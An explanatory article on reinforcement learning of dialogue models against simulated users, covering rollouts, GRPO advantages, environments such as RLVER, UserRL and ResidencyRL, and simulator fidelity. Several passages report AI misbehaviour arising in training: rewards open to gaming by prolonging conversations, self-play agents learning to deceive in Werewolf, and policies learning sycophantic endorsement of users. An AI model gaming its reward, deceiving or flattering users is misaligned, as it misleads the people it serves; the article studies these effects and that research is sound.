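# Training dialogue models by reinforcement learning against simulated users: environments, rewards and reward hacking

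## How a dialogue model learns from conversations with a simulated user

A dialogue model is a language model that holds conversations, for example as a general assistant, a tutor or a companion character. Developers usually finish training one with reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Most of this work has scored single replies, but conversations run over several turns, and whether a reply was good can depend on what the other person does next. Training on whole conversations requires a user for each of many thousands of conversations. Using people is slow and expensive, and a half-trained model may treat them badly, so researchers have a second language model play the user.

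In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The second model is the simulated user, and one complete conversation between the two is called a rollout.

Simulated users were already a common substitute for real people in dialogue research before large language models. Dhingra, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access*, used one to train KB-InfoBot, a program that helps a person find a film in a database. The simulated user followed simple rules to pick a target film, open with a few facts about it, and then answer the program's questions or reply that it did not know. It also gave a reward of up to 2 points if the target was among the top five results, −1 for a failure, and −0.1 for every turn, with a limit of ten turns. One version of the program succeeded in 80% of simulated conversations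 and 74% of conversations with people. Another had the highest success rate in simulation but did poorly with people, who used words outside the simulator's small vocabulary. Language models later made hand-written rules unnecessary. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, prompted one model to play a user and another to play the assistant in negotiation, emotional support and tutoring, for at most eight turns, while a third model scored whether the conversation had reached its goal. They trained only a small planner that chose the assistant's next strategy from a fixed list, whereas the systems described below train the dialogue model itself.

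### One training step

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained an assistant of 3 billion parameters against several simulated users. Their settings give a sense of the scale. One step goes like this:

1. The training program samples a batch of scenarios. A scenario is the starting material of one conversation. In most of these runs it was a real person's opening message from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models, together with a short summary of what that person wanted. A batch held 64 scenarios.
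2. The policy and the simulated user take turns until the simulated user gives an end signal or the conversation reaches its limit, here five exchanges. The policy plays each scenario five times, which makes 320 rollouts. The simulated user is frozen, so its own weights do not change.
3. Two judges score every rollout. A judge is a language model with written instructions for scoring, in this case for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 10. The average of the two scores is the reward.
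4. The algorithm compares the five rollouts of each scenario and gives each one an advantage, a number for how much better or worse it scored than the others.
5. The program adjusts the policy's weights. Tokens (word pieces) that the policy wrote in above-average rollouts become more likely, and those from below-average rollouts less likely. The simulated user's tokens remain in the text as context, but the update skips them.

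A full run took about 300 such steps, or on the order of 100,000 simulated conversations, and lasted three days on eight graphics processors. Only two of the eight trained the policy. Two others ran the simulated user and four ran the judges, which is why this kind of training takes so much more computation than training on, say, mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

### What the policy sees, and what it controls

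The policy's observation at turn *t* is the conversation through the user's latest message, and its action is a whole reply. The user then responds, and the longer conversation becomes the next observation. The user acts as the transition function, which determines the next state from the current state and an action, as the rules do in a board game. During training, the user is a language model with its own behavioral tendencies.

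In the set-up of Suh and colleagues, the simulated user and the judges receive a summary of the user's intention, but the policy has to infer that intention from the messages. This is called partial observability, and the information the policy can't see is the hidden state. Real conversations are similar, since people rarely say everything they want in their first message. Partial observability also gives the policy a reason to ask clarifying questions. It gets no immediate reward for asking one, but the answer can provide information that raises the score of the whole conversation.

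Why does the update skip the user's tokens? An appendix by Dhingra and colleagues gives the derivation. The probability of a conversation is a product, with one factor for each of the policy's actions and one for each response of the user. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The next step asks how that sum changes when the policy's weights change, and the user's terms drop out, because the policy's weights do not appear in them. What remains is

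gradient = average over rollouts of [ reward × Σₜ ∇ log π(replyₜ | conversation so farₜ) ]

where π is the probability that the policy assigns to its own reply. The user still matters a great deal, but only by way of which conversations occur and how well they score. One practical consequence is that the training program needs no equations for the user's behaviour. Samples of it are enough.

### Computing the advantage

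The formula above works with raw rewards, but it works badly if every reward is, for instance, between 6 and 8, since it then pushes up everything the policy does. The algorithm needs a baseline. Older methods often train a separate network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, does without that network and uses the average of several attempts at the same problem:

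advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a user asks for a cover letter without saying which job it is for. The policy plays this scenario four times. In rollout A, it asks about the job and then writes a suitable letter. In B and C, it writes a generic letter and revises it after the user complains. In D, it never finds out what the job is. The four rewards below have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3.

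| Rollout | Reward | Reward − mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +5 | +1.67 |
| B | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| C | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| D | 1 | −3 | −1.00 |

In the basic version, every token the policy wrote in rollout A gets the same advantage of +1.67, including those in any clumsy sentences in its third turn. The advantages measure only how each rollout scored relative to the others. If all four rollouts had scored 3, or all four had scored 9, each advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the scenario in that step.

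The comparison is fair only if the attempts face the same scenario. Suh and colleagues gave some of their simulated users personas, including an impatient one. An impatient user tends to produce lower scores whatever the policy does, so they made sure that all rollouts in a group shared one persona. Otherwise the advantage would partly reflect which persona each rollout happened to get.

Some methods omit the division by the standard deviation. If the four rewards had been 4.5, 3.9, 3.9 and 3.7, the advantages would be the same as those in the table, although the differences are a tenth of the size and might only be noise in the judge's scores. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects to the division because it weights scenarios differently depending on their difficulty, and its variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026)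 derives the size of this effect for pass-or-fail rewards. If the policy succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a scenario, a small improvement on that scenario has weight 1/√(p(1−p)) with the division and 1 without it. The weight with the division is 2 for a scenario that the policy passes half the time and about 10 for one that it passes once in a hundred attempts.

### Three jobs, and two meanings of role-play

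The simulated user always writes the user's next turn. In some papers, it also outputs a state, such as its mood or current strategy, in a field that the policy cannot read. It may also rate the policy, in which case the reward comes from the same model that wrote the user's lines.

Suh and colleagues used separate judges for the rating. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), the simulated user fills in several fields at each turn, but the agent receives only the utterance. Ordinary GRPO discards the other fields. The paper's method, FACA, uses the strategy field after the rollout is complete to add a second advantage term. KB-InfoBot's simulated user rated the policy, but only by looking for the target film in a list. Having a language model both play the user and rate the policy is riskier, because a single flaw, such as a readiness to agree, can distort both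 the conversation and the score.

Some projects also train the simulated user with reinforcement learning before freezing it. *MIMESIS* (2026) therefore has two rewards, one for the simulated user's output and one for the agent's task performance, and only the second trains the policy.

The word "role-play" is also ambiguous. Suh and colleagues call a simulator "role-playing" if it is a general-purpose model prompted to act as a human user, in contrast to one that they fine-tuned on messages from real people. In companion apps and interactive fiction, the word describes the product: the policy plays a fictional character and the customer talks to it. Training a companion model involves both kinds of role-play, since one model plays the customer and the other plays the character. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, reserve "role play"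 for the imitation of a particular real or fictional individual and classify a generic "20-year-old programmer" as persona-level simulation.

### Why not train on recorded conversations?

Static-context training needs no simulated user, so it takes less compute. The developer cuts off a recorded conversation between a person and an assistant after one of the person's messages, has the policy write the next reply, and scores only that reply. The great advantage of this method is that the person's messages are real. Its weakness is that the assistant's earlier turns usually come from another model and the exercise ends after one reply, so the policy is never trained on how a conversation develops from its own earlier turns.

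Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) described this problem earlier in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. They consider a rater choosing between a direct answer and a request for more details. Direct answers are usually better, but a question may be better if the chatbot has too little information, and the rater cannot tell without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot then does. So they collected preferences between whole conversations. In their test environment, a teacher model taught a topic to a student model with its own learning habits. With 3-billion-parameter policies, a judge preferred conversations from a conversation-level version of the usual preference training over those from a single-turn version 82% of the time, and those from their own algorithm 95% of the time. With 770-million-parameter policies, the figures were only 55% and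 72%. The judge was the language model whose preferences the training was meant to match, and no people took part in the evaluation, so these results measure agreement with that model.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, describe what goes wrong in deployment with the example of a mathematics tutor. The tutor makes a small mistake in its first turn. The student is confused or objects, and the conversation is now unlike any of the expert-guided ones in the training data. A policy that has never had to recover from its own mistake is then likely to make more of them. The paper puts a bound on the damage. Let εᵢ measure how far the policy's behaviour at turn *i* departs from that of the model which produced the recordings. Over a conversation of *H* turns, the expected total reward of the two can differ by at most

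R_max × Σᵢ (H − i) εᵢ  (i from 0 to H − 1)

where R_max is the largest possible reward per turn. Early departures count most, because they affect all the turns that follow. If ε is the same at each turn, the sum is ε·H(H+1)/2, so a conversation twice as long has a bound nearly four times as large. This is a worst case and no forecast. The same paper also proves a bound of identical form for the difference between a simulated user and a real one. Interactive training removes one source of compounding error and brings in another.

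The experiment in that paper compares the two kinds of training directly. The policy was Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. The tasks were mathematics tutoring, scored by the accuracy of the final answer, and document editing, scored by BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text. The two interactive runs used 32 rollouts per scenario and up to seven rounds of dialogue. One used a simulated user that was only prompted, and the other used a version fine-tuned on example conversations.

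| Training | Tutoring accuracy (%) | Editing (BLEU) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.3 | 32.2 | 57.3 |
| Static context | 85.0 | 33.8 | 59.4 |
| Interactive, prompted user | 89.3 | 26.1 | 57.7 |
| Interactive, fine-tuned user | 91.5 | 34.6 | 63.1 |

Interactive training clearly helped on tutoring. On editing, the run with the prompted user scored well below static training and even below the original model, which does not fit the paper's claim that interactive training consistently wins. Training with the fine-tuned user recovered the loss, but its 0.8-point lead over static training is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Wang and colleagues present the fine-tuning as alignment with human behaviour, but the example conversations came from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user. The same model played the user in the final evaluation, so the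 best run had trained with a simulated user that was fine-tuned to imitate the one used to test it.

Suh and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for using recordings. They trained one assistant by the static method on WildChat, a set of real users' conversations, and compared it with their interactively trained assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. The static assistant beat every assistant trained with a prompted simulator, with win rates from 57% to 63%. It was about even with the assistant whose simulated user had learned from human messages, with a win rate of 49.3%. WildBench favours static training because it supplies a fixed conversation and asks only for the last reply, so an assistant gets no credit for asking a good question earlier. When the same assistants held whole conversations with five different simulated users, the one trained with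 the human-derived simulator scored higher than the static one every time, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. These gains are small given how much more computation interactive training needs. A developer who has good recordings of real users, and only a prompted model to simulate them, may well do better with the recordings.

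## Building the environment: scenarios, hidden state, turns and stopping rules

In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything the policy interacts with. For a dialogue model, that means the scenarios, the simulated user who acts them out, the rules for ending a conversation and the calculation of the reward. Developers can design each of these in many ways, and their choices can have large effects. In one experiment described below, the same model, trained with the same algorithm, scored 62 out of 100 after training with one simulated user and 20 with a stricter one.

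### RLVER from start to finish

In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to comfort people who talk about a personal problem. They took their simulated user from SAGE, a test of emotional skill that *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) introduced and tried on 18 language models.

Each scenario consists of a persona, a situation, a hidden intention and an open goal, which is always to have a heart-to-heart talk. A language model creates the persona from three sentences from everyday chats and some character traits, inferring a name, age, occupation, hobbies and way of speaking. It then writes the situation from the hidden intention and an event topic, such as how to break up with a partner. The situation covers what happened and when, who is in conflict with whom, and what the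 person has already tried. It also specifies how the person talks in a good or bad mood, and which kinds of reply will improve or worsen that mood. Without those instructions, the simulated user's reactions would depend on what the language model generally treats as a kind reply.

The 500 training scenarios cover eight hidden intentions, with 57 to 66 scenarios for each. Some users want a patient listener, some want useful advice, and others want a critical analysis of what went wrong. A sympathetic reply without analysis therefore pleases some users and annoys others, so the policy has to work out from the messages what each user wants.

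After every reply, the simulated user takes two steps. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model, carries out both.

1. It updates an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100. The prompt asks what the reply was trying to express, whether it fits the hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels about it. The answer ends with a change of between −10 and +10, which the program adds to the score.
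2. It writes the user's next message. This second prompt contains the new emotion score and the analysis from the first step. Scores from 40 to 70 count as neutral and scores from 10 to 40 as low, and the tone of the message has to match. The user may hint at its needs but must not reveal the hidden intention.

One rollout looks roughly like this:

```
function rollout(scenario, policy, user, max_turns):
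    emotion  = scenario.starting_emotion
    dialogue = [scenario.opening_message]

    repeat up to max_turns times:
        reply = policy(dialogue)            # sees only the messages
        add reply to dialogue

        analysis, change = user.react(scenario, emotion, dialogue)
        emotion = limit(emotion + change, 0, 100)

        message = user.answer(scenario, emotion, analysis, dialogue)
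        add message to dialogue

        if emotion == 0 or emotion == 100:
            stop

    return dialogue, emotion / 100          # the second value is the reward
```

The reward for the whole conversation is

r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the emotion score after the last turn. The route does not matter: a user who drops to 20 and recovers to 90 gives the same reward as one who climbs steadily to 90. The limit of 10 points per turn means that no single reply can decide the outcome. A user who starts at 40 needs at least six very good replies to reach 100, and at least four very bad ones to reach zero. The paper's main text allows at most ten turns, although its list of settings gives eight.

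In training on mathematics, "verifiable" means that a program can check the answer. Here it means that the simulated user writes down its reasons before it changes the score. A language model still makes the judgment, and scores that are verifiable in this sense may still be open to gaming.

Wang, Ma and colleagues compared GRPO, using four rollouts per scenario, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that gets its baseline from a separate network. They also compared a thinking prompt, which required the policy to write private reasoning before each reply, with a non-thinking prompt, which had it reply directly. The thinking policy got a reward of zero if it broke the required format. In the table, "success" means that the conversation ended with the highest possible emotion score and "failure" that it ended below 10.

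| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Success | Failure | Chit-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, non-thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, non-thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

The rise from 13.3 to 79.2 on the Sentient Benchmark brought a small model close to the best commercial models of mid-2025. But that benchmark is SAGE itself, so the simulated user and the eight hidden intentions were the same as in training, and only the scenarios were new to the policy. The chit-chat test is more informative about transfer. Its users want an everyday conversation, and some of them wait passively for the other side to make it interesting. On this test, the best version trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro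 by 21 points and still failed in 30% of its conversations. This test also used a SAGE-style simulated user, so neither column measures how people would react. The training did little damage elsewhere, with accuracy on a set of mathematics problems falling from 77.8% to 76.6%.

Thinking helped a great deal with PPO and only slightly with GRPO. A judge rated the thinking version trained with PPO higher for empathy and insight into the user's real concern, while the non-thinking version did better at practical suggestions.

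### Letting rules keep track of the task

In RLVER, a language model determines both the user's state and the score. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Salesforce, uses ordinary code for as much of this work as possible. It has eight environments, called gyms after a widely used software standard. In each one, the policy has at most three kinds of move: talking to the user, searching for information, or submitting an answer.

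In TelepathyGym, the policy asks yes-or-no questions to work out what the user is thinking of. In TravelGym, it must discover the user's preferences before booking a trip, and in TurtleGym it reconstructs the hidden twist behind a strange story. In most gyms, a language model writes the user's lines, but fixed rules decide how the task advances. FunctionGym needs no language model for the user. The policy submits four numbers, gets back the result of a secret formula, and must eventually predict the result for a test case.

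Rules work less well when the goal is to change the user. In PersuadeGym, the simulated user starts out strongly agreeing with a controversial statement, and the policy argues against it. In a single call, a language model writes the user's response and picks the user's new position on a seven-point scale. Code then divides the number of points moved by six to get the reward. Although this calculation is exact, the reward still depends on the position the language model picked.

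Qian and colleagues trained on five gyms and kept three for testing. Training raised the average score of their best 4-billion-parameter model across all eight from 0.29 to 0.53, compared with 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the improvement came from gyms it had trained on, such as TravelGym, where its score rose from 0.14 to 0.51. The training did not produce a general skill in dealing with users, since the model improved clearly on only one of the three test gyms, TelepathyGym (0.49 to 0.61), and hardly at all on the other two.

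Strict rules also make simulated users behave less like real people. The simulated user in TelepathyGym can answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe". When people replaced it, the same model's success rate rose from 61% to 78%, because they treated the game as a joint effort and volunteered hints.

### One model for every part

Both of these projects use a frozen simulated user. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead presents OMAR, a framework developed at Microsoft in which a single model plays every participant in the conversation and learns from all of the parts at once. This is self-play, the method that improved Go programs by having them play against themselves.

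One environment is SOTOPIA, a collection of social situations in which two characters each have their own goals and a private secret. For example, a grower wants to sell apples at $2.00 a pound and a shopkeeper wants to pay $1.50. The model receives a different persona prompt for each character. Both characters write at the same time, read each other's messages, and write again, for up to five turns each. A judge then scores each character on seven criteria, including whether they reached their goal and what happened to the relationship. The other environment is Werewolf, a party game in which a few players hide their identity from the rest. The program gives the winning side a reward of 1 and the losing side 0, with a discount for players who were voted out early.

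Self-play changes the advantage calculation. GRPO compares several attempts at the same scenario, but OMAR's parallel outputs belong to different characters in one conversation, so a buyer's score cannot serve as a baseline for a seller's. Jiang and colleagues therefore used PPO.

The trained model was better than the untrained one at seeking compromises and mutual benefit in 100 conversations between the two, even though it had trained on characters with opposing goals. In Werewolf, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves who survived to the end had concealed their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. Deception is part of Werewolf, but few developers would want an assistant to learn it from its environment.

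If both sides change during self-play training, a rising reward may only mean that the partner has become easier to deal with. Small models also make poor partners. In OMAR, they often repeated the game's instructions or one another's lines, and training failed without example conversations, a quality filter and early stopping. Self-play makes most sense for negotiations and games, where all participants need similar skills, whereas an assistant and its user usually have quite different jobs.

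### Who gets to know what

The policy should get about as much information as it would after deployment. The simulated user needs the details of its own circumstances, and the scorer often needs the correct answer as well. Keeping this information separate takes some effort when language models play all three roles.

In IntentionGym, one of the UserRL environments, a user makes a vague request and the policy asks questions to find out what is missing. One model call writes the user's reply without seeing the list of missing details, so it cannot reveal the list. A separate call, which has the list, decides which details the question covered. The reward is 1.0 for an important detail, 0.7 for a medium one and 0.4 for a minor one, minus 0.2 for every extra detail in the same question. The deduction discourages the policy from asking about everything at once.

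In the most elaborate version, *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to interview patients, diagnose them and plan treatment. One simulated patient is Wendi, a polite but terse 33-year-old with swollen lips. She suspects an allergy, but two weeks ago she started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause this kind of swelling. If the policy asks about medication, she says she takes a blood pressure pill. She identifies the drug only if asked directly for its name or class, not if asked "anything else I should know?" Like all patients in this environment, she answers only the first question when the policy asks several together.

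The simulated patient never sees the policy's private reasoning, the diagnosis it submits or the scoring rubric, because the patient might pick up the policy's suspected diagnosis and confirm it. The judge receives the full scenario, including the correct diagnosis. The frozen user in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* also cannot see the agent's reasoning or raw tool results. Developers can hide too much from simulated users, since real users do inspect the work they get. *PersonaForge* (2026) tells its simulated users to check calculations and code, and to object when something is wrong.

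About 2% of ResidencyRL's training mix consisted of adversarial cases. In some of these, the patient plays down an emergency and resists advice to call an ambulance. At the mildest of three levels, the patient gives in after one direct question, and at the hardest it keeps up the deception for several turns. On new adversarial cases, training reduced the share of conversations in which the policy missed a critical question from 65.5% to 43.5%, and the share in which it missed a warning sign from 45.5% to 31.5%. The share in which it underestimated the urgency did not improve (4.0% before, 4.5% after). These tests used the same kind of scenario as training and the same rubric as the reward. In a more independent check, clinicians compared the models from before and after training on 97 cases, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained one in 87.6%. The model has not yet been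 tested in trials with real patients.

Hiding the user's intention can also have side effects. In RLVER, 66 of the 500 users want to hear that they are not at fault, and 57 want praise for what they did, so 24.6% seek validation. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) took this share as their default, varied it from 0 to 50%, and tested the resulting policies on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The policy could not tell who wanted validation, so it learned to endorse everyone more readily. Revealing the intention during training did not fix the problem, because the policy then mostly endorsed the users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. The mix of hidden intentions is therefore a training setting, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers report it.

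### Variety in scenarios and users

If a developer collects popular scenarios, many of them will be alike. MiniMax, the company behind the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, had this problem with more than a million descriptions of characters and users. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes how, for a while, "domineering CEOs" were so common in the material that the model risked becoming aggressive in general.

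MiniMax's remedy was to sample evenly across identities, attitudes, events, personalities and relationships, rather than in proportion to how often each occurs. The sample no longer resembles actual use, which might be a drawback for a developer who cares mainly about the average customer. MiniMax had a commercial reason to accept this, because even its niche characters have loyal users. ResidencyRL combines the two approaches. Its patients' ages, names and home towns follow American statistics, but their complaints are drawn equally from 81 conditions, because a missed diagnosis does the most harm when the disease is rare. A second model then checks each case for medical errors, and a filter removes near-duplicates.

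MiniMax gives its simulated customers different styles of play, because varied characters are of limited use if every customer behaves the same way. Customers can be active or passive, prefer a fast plot or a slow one, and either immerse themselves in the story or comment on it from outside. A separate planning model also reviews the conversation from the customer's side. If the story has become repetitive, the planner picks a new incident or a flashback from prepared material and suggests a direction. This addresses a common weakness of simulated users, which tend to follow the other model's lead.

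At random points, the pipeline also lets the character or the customer send several messages in a row, as people do when they add an afterthought or get no answer. Most training environments use strict turn-taking, so they don't train policies to handle this.

This pipeline produces example conversations for the policy to imitate. It generates several candidates for each turn, keeps the best, and regularly has another model rewrite the latest passage to remove contradictions. Such editing works for examples, but a reinforcement learning rollout must keep the policy's own output, including its mistakes, or the update would credit the policy with text it didn't write. For its later reinforcement learning stage, MiniMax relied on a large team of human annotators who used the product as customers would.

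### Turn limits and endings

A longer conversation allows more time for an early question to prove useful, but every extra turn requires more computation. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a conversation benchmark, uses ten turns, a middle value, because comparable tests range from 4 to 15. The number of turns varies much more across training environments.

| Environment | Longest conversation | What can end it sooner |
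|---|---|---|
| RLVER | 10 turns | The emotion score reaches 0 or 100 |
| UserRL | 16 turns | A correct answer, or a fully persuaded user |
| OMAR (SOTOPIA) | 5 turns per character | A character reaches its goal or leaves |
| ResidencyRL | 60 patient turns | The policy files its documents and closes the case |

Short turn limits hide some problems. MiniMax found that the writing of most models gets worse after about turn 20, while their replies keep getting longer. A policy trained on ten-turn conversations never gets that far, so it can't learn to avoid these problems.

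With a long turn limit and no penalty for length, ResidencyRL's policy asked about every symptom it could generate. The team added a penalty that rises from 0.1 at 30 turns to 1.0 at 40, on a reward scale from −3 to 3. The median conversation still lengthened during training, from about 18 to 23 turns, close to the average of 21 that Liévin and colleagues cite for text consultations with an earlier Google system.

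Environments also differ in who may end the conversation. ResidencyRL leaves this to the policy, because judging when to stop asking questions is part of a doctor's job, and deducts 0.5 if the policy fails to close the case. Most other designs let the user leave. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), the simulated user stops, sometimes abruptly, when it has what it wanted, when its frustration peaks or when it has nothing left to ask. *UXBench Pro* (2026), which tests models rather than training them, has the simulated user choose at every turn whether to continue or leave. The user also rates its progress, the emotional and cognitive fit of the reply, and its wish to continue, each from 1 to 5.

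The stopping rule has to suit the reward. RLVER's simulated user says goodbye when its emotion score reaches 100, which is also the maximum reward, so the policy gains nothing by prolonging the conversation. If the reward were the sum of the emotion scores over all turns, a policy could increase it by keeping a fairly contented user talking.

If simulated users can leave in anger, their emotions also need to change believably. In Mind2Dialogue, a user's beliefs and values may change only slowly and for a good reason, while its emotions and immediate intentions respond to each message. A user can therefore calm down after an apology without giving up its opinion.

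### How difficult the user should be

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested whether a more demanding simulated user trains a better policy. Their stricter user never reveals its hidden intention and reacts well only if the policy addresses that intention, whereas the ordinary user also responds to general encouragement. On the same set of prepared replies, the ordinary user's mood improved 52.4% of the time and the strict user's 33.1%. The strict user also expressed less of what it felt and needed (63.6% against 78.6%). All four policies below were trained with PPO.

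| Policy | Trained with | Score with ordinary users | Score with strict users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Ordinary user | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Thinking | Strict user | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Non-thinking | Ordinary user | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Non-thinking | Strict user | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the strict user gave worse results on every test, including the one with strict users. This is probably because a weak policy rarely did anything the strict user liked, so there was little good behaviour to reinforce. The strict user was both harder to please and harder to read, and the experiment cannot show which difference caused the worse results. It also tested only two levels of difficulty, which is too few to find the best one.

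The right difficulty surely depends on the policy. ResidencyRL could use deceptive patients because it started from a strong model. Qian and colleagues first had to train their small models on example conversations from GPT-4o, and without that step, reinforcement learning soon stopped helping. Since a policy improves during training, a simulated user who is too difficult at first may later be too easy.

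*Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the difficulty during training. It keeps RLVER's general plan, including a frozen simulated user, and adds instructions about how that user behaves. The user can disclose its problems late, conditionally or freely, its emotions can be moderate or intense, and its trust has four levels. These settings give 24 combinations, all hidden from the policy. All rollouts in a group share the same scenario and combination.

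An inner loop trains the policy with GRPO in the usual way. An outer loop decides which combinations to practise next. It counts a rollout as a pass if the final emotion score reaches a threshold, and estimates the pass rate *p* for each combination and each type of hidden intention. The priority of a combination is then

priority = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

which is 1 if half the attempts pass, 0.5 if a quarter or three quarters pass, and 0 if all or none do. Groups of mixed success are the useful ones, because they contain good and bad conversations under identical conditions. The method adds a bonus for combinations that it has rarely tried, and reserves a share of the training for random choices. A combination that was hopeless at the start can therefore return once the policy has improved. All this requires no additional rollouts, since the outer loop reuses scores that the inner loop needs anyway.

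Qwen3-8B scored 53.9 on SAGE before this training. The RLVER method with evenly distributed practice raised its score to an average of 72.0 over three training runs. The dual-loop method reached 79.2, and its worst run (78.1) beat RLVER's best (73.8). Adding the 24 combinations without the outer loop gave only 69.4, so the gain came from the selection rather than the extra variety. Human raters who did not know which system they were reading preferred the dual-loop result, giving it an average of 3.5 out of 4 against 3.0. Small differences in scores may not be reliable, since the three RLVER runs were almost four points apart, about as much as thinking had appeared to add with GRPO in the original experiment.

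Wei and colleagues show the difference with the example of a 23-year-old illustrator whose partner belittles her art. She is suspicious and angry, and her hidden need is recognition as an artist. Her emotion score starts at 40. The untrained model offers general relationship advice, and her score ends at 45. The policy trained by the RLVER method takes her side against her partner, telling her she is right and that he chose to ignore her. This echoes her hostility and makes her angrier, and her score falls to 10. The dual-loop policy talks about the work she put into a drawing and what her art means to her, and her score rises to 98.

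This is only one conversation, and the winning method's developers chose it. Still, the reward worked as intended here, since the policy that encouraged the user's anger received only 0.10. A correct final reward does not help much if the policy has had too little practice with users like this one, and even practice across all 500 scenarios had not taught it the difference between taking a user's feelings seriously and joining in the attack.

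## How faithful the simulated user has to be

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs with simulated users and how it performs with people. Robotics has the same problem, where a controller can adapt to the exact friction of its simulator and then fail on a real floor. No simulated user copies a person perfectly, so a developer needs to know which differences harm the trained policy.

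### Five kinds of fidelity

Researchers use words such as "realistic" and "faithful" for at least five different properties:

- Natural wording: the messages look as if a person had typed them.
- A stable persona: the user's character, beliefs and condition do not change without a reason.
- Pursuit of the goal: the user conveys everything it is supposed to want before it ends the conversation.
- A realistic spread of reactions: over many conversations, simulated users complain, digress and change their minds about as often as real ones.
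- Usefulness for training: a policy trained against the simulator does better with people.

A simulator that is better at staying on task can be worse at sounding human. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators on 2,000 tasks, each with one to seven pieces of information to convey. GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted to act as a user, conveyed 79.7% of the information, but its messages fooled at least one of three AI-text detectors in only 10.2% of conversations. The simulator that Suh and colleagues fine-tuned on real people's messages fooled at least one detector in 40.9% of conversations but conveyed only 60.7% of the information. These results don't show which of the two would train the better assistant.

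### An experiment in which only the simulator changes

Suh and colleagues propose to judge a simulator by the assistant trained against it. They varied only the simulated user and kept the starting assistant, the judges, the scoring instructions and the algorithm the same. All the simulators in their main comparison run on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Three are prompted: the simplest writes every message itself from a description of the user's intention, another continues from a real person's opening message, and a third receives a random persona. The fourth is fine-tuned on about 269,000 English conversations from WildChat to write the human's next message.

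The first test of the trained assistants was WildBench, a set of 1,024 requests that each come with a checklist of about 11 items. Three language models not used in the training judged which items each reply satisfied.

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate over untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Prompted, writes every message | 53.6% | 55.4% |
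| Prompted, real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Prompted, with a persona | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Each step towards realism helped. The persona version achieved almost two thirds of the fine-tuned simulator's improvement without training the simulator. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the simplest prompted one was largest in creative writing (12.9 points) and close to zero in mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on following what the user wants.

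WildBench comes from the same source as the fine-tuning data, which might favour the fine-tuned simulator, so the test with people matters more. Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants, who each chose something to write, such as a blog post about learning a language. For at least five turns, participants picked the better of two anonymous assistants' replies, shown side by side, and the conversation continued from that reply. The assistant trained with the simplest prompted user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so the training made no detectable difference. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% with the one trained with the prompted user (53.4 to 61.1). Participants often described the writing of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned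 user as personal and natural, though some found it too long or too literary.

This is good evidence that the choice of simulator matters to real users, but the 50.6% applies only to the weakest of the three prompted simulators, and people never tried the persona version. The fine-tuned simulator also started from real opening messages, which the simplest prompted one did not have, and on WildBench those openings alone accounted for 3.0 of the 7.9 points separating the two. Because conversations continued from the preferred reply, each assistant often had to build on the other's text, which probably made their differences look smaller.

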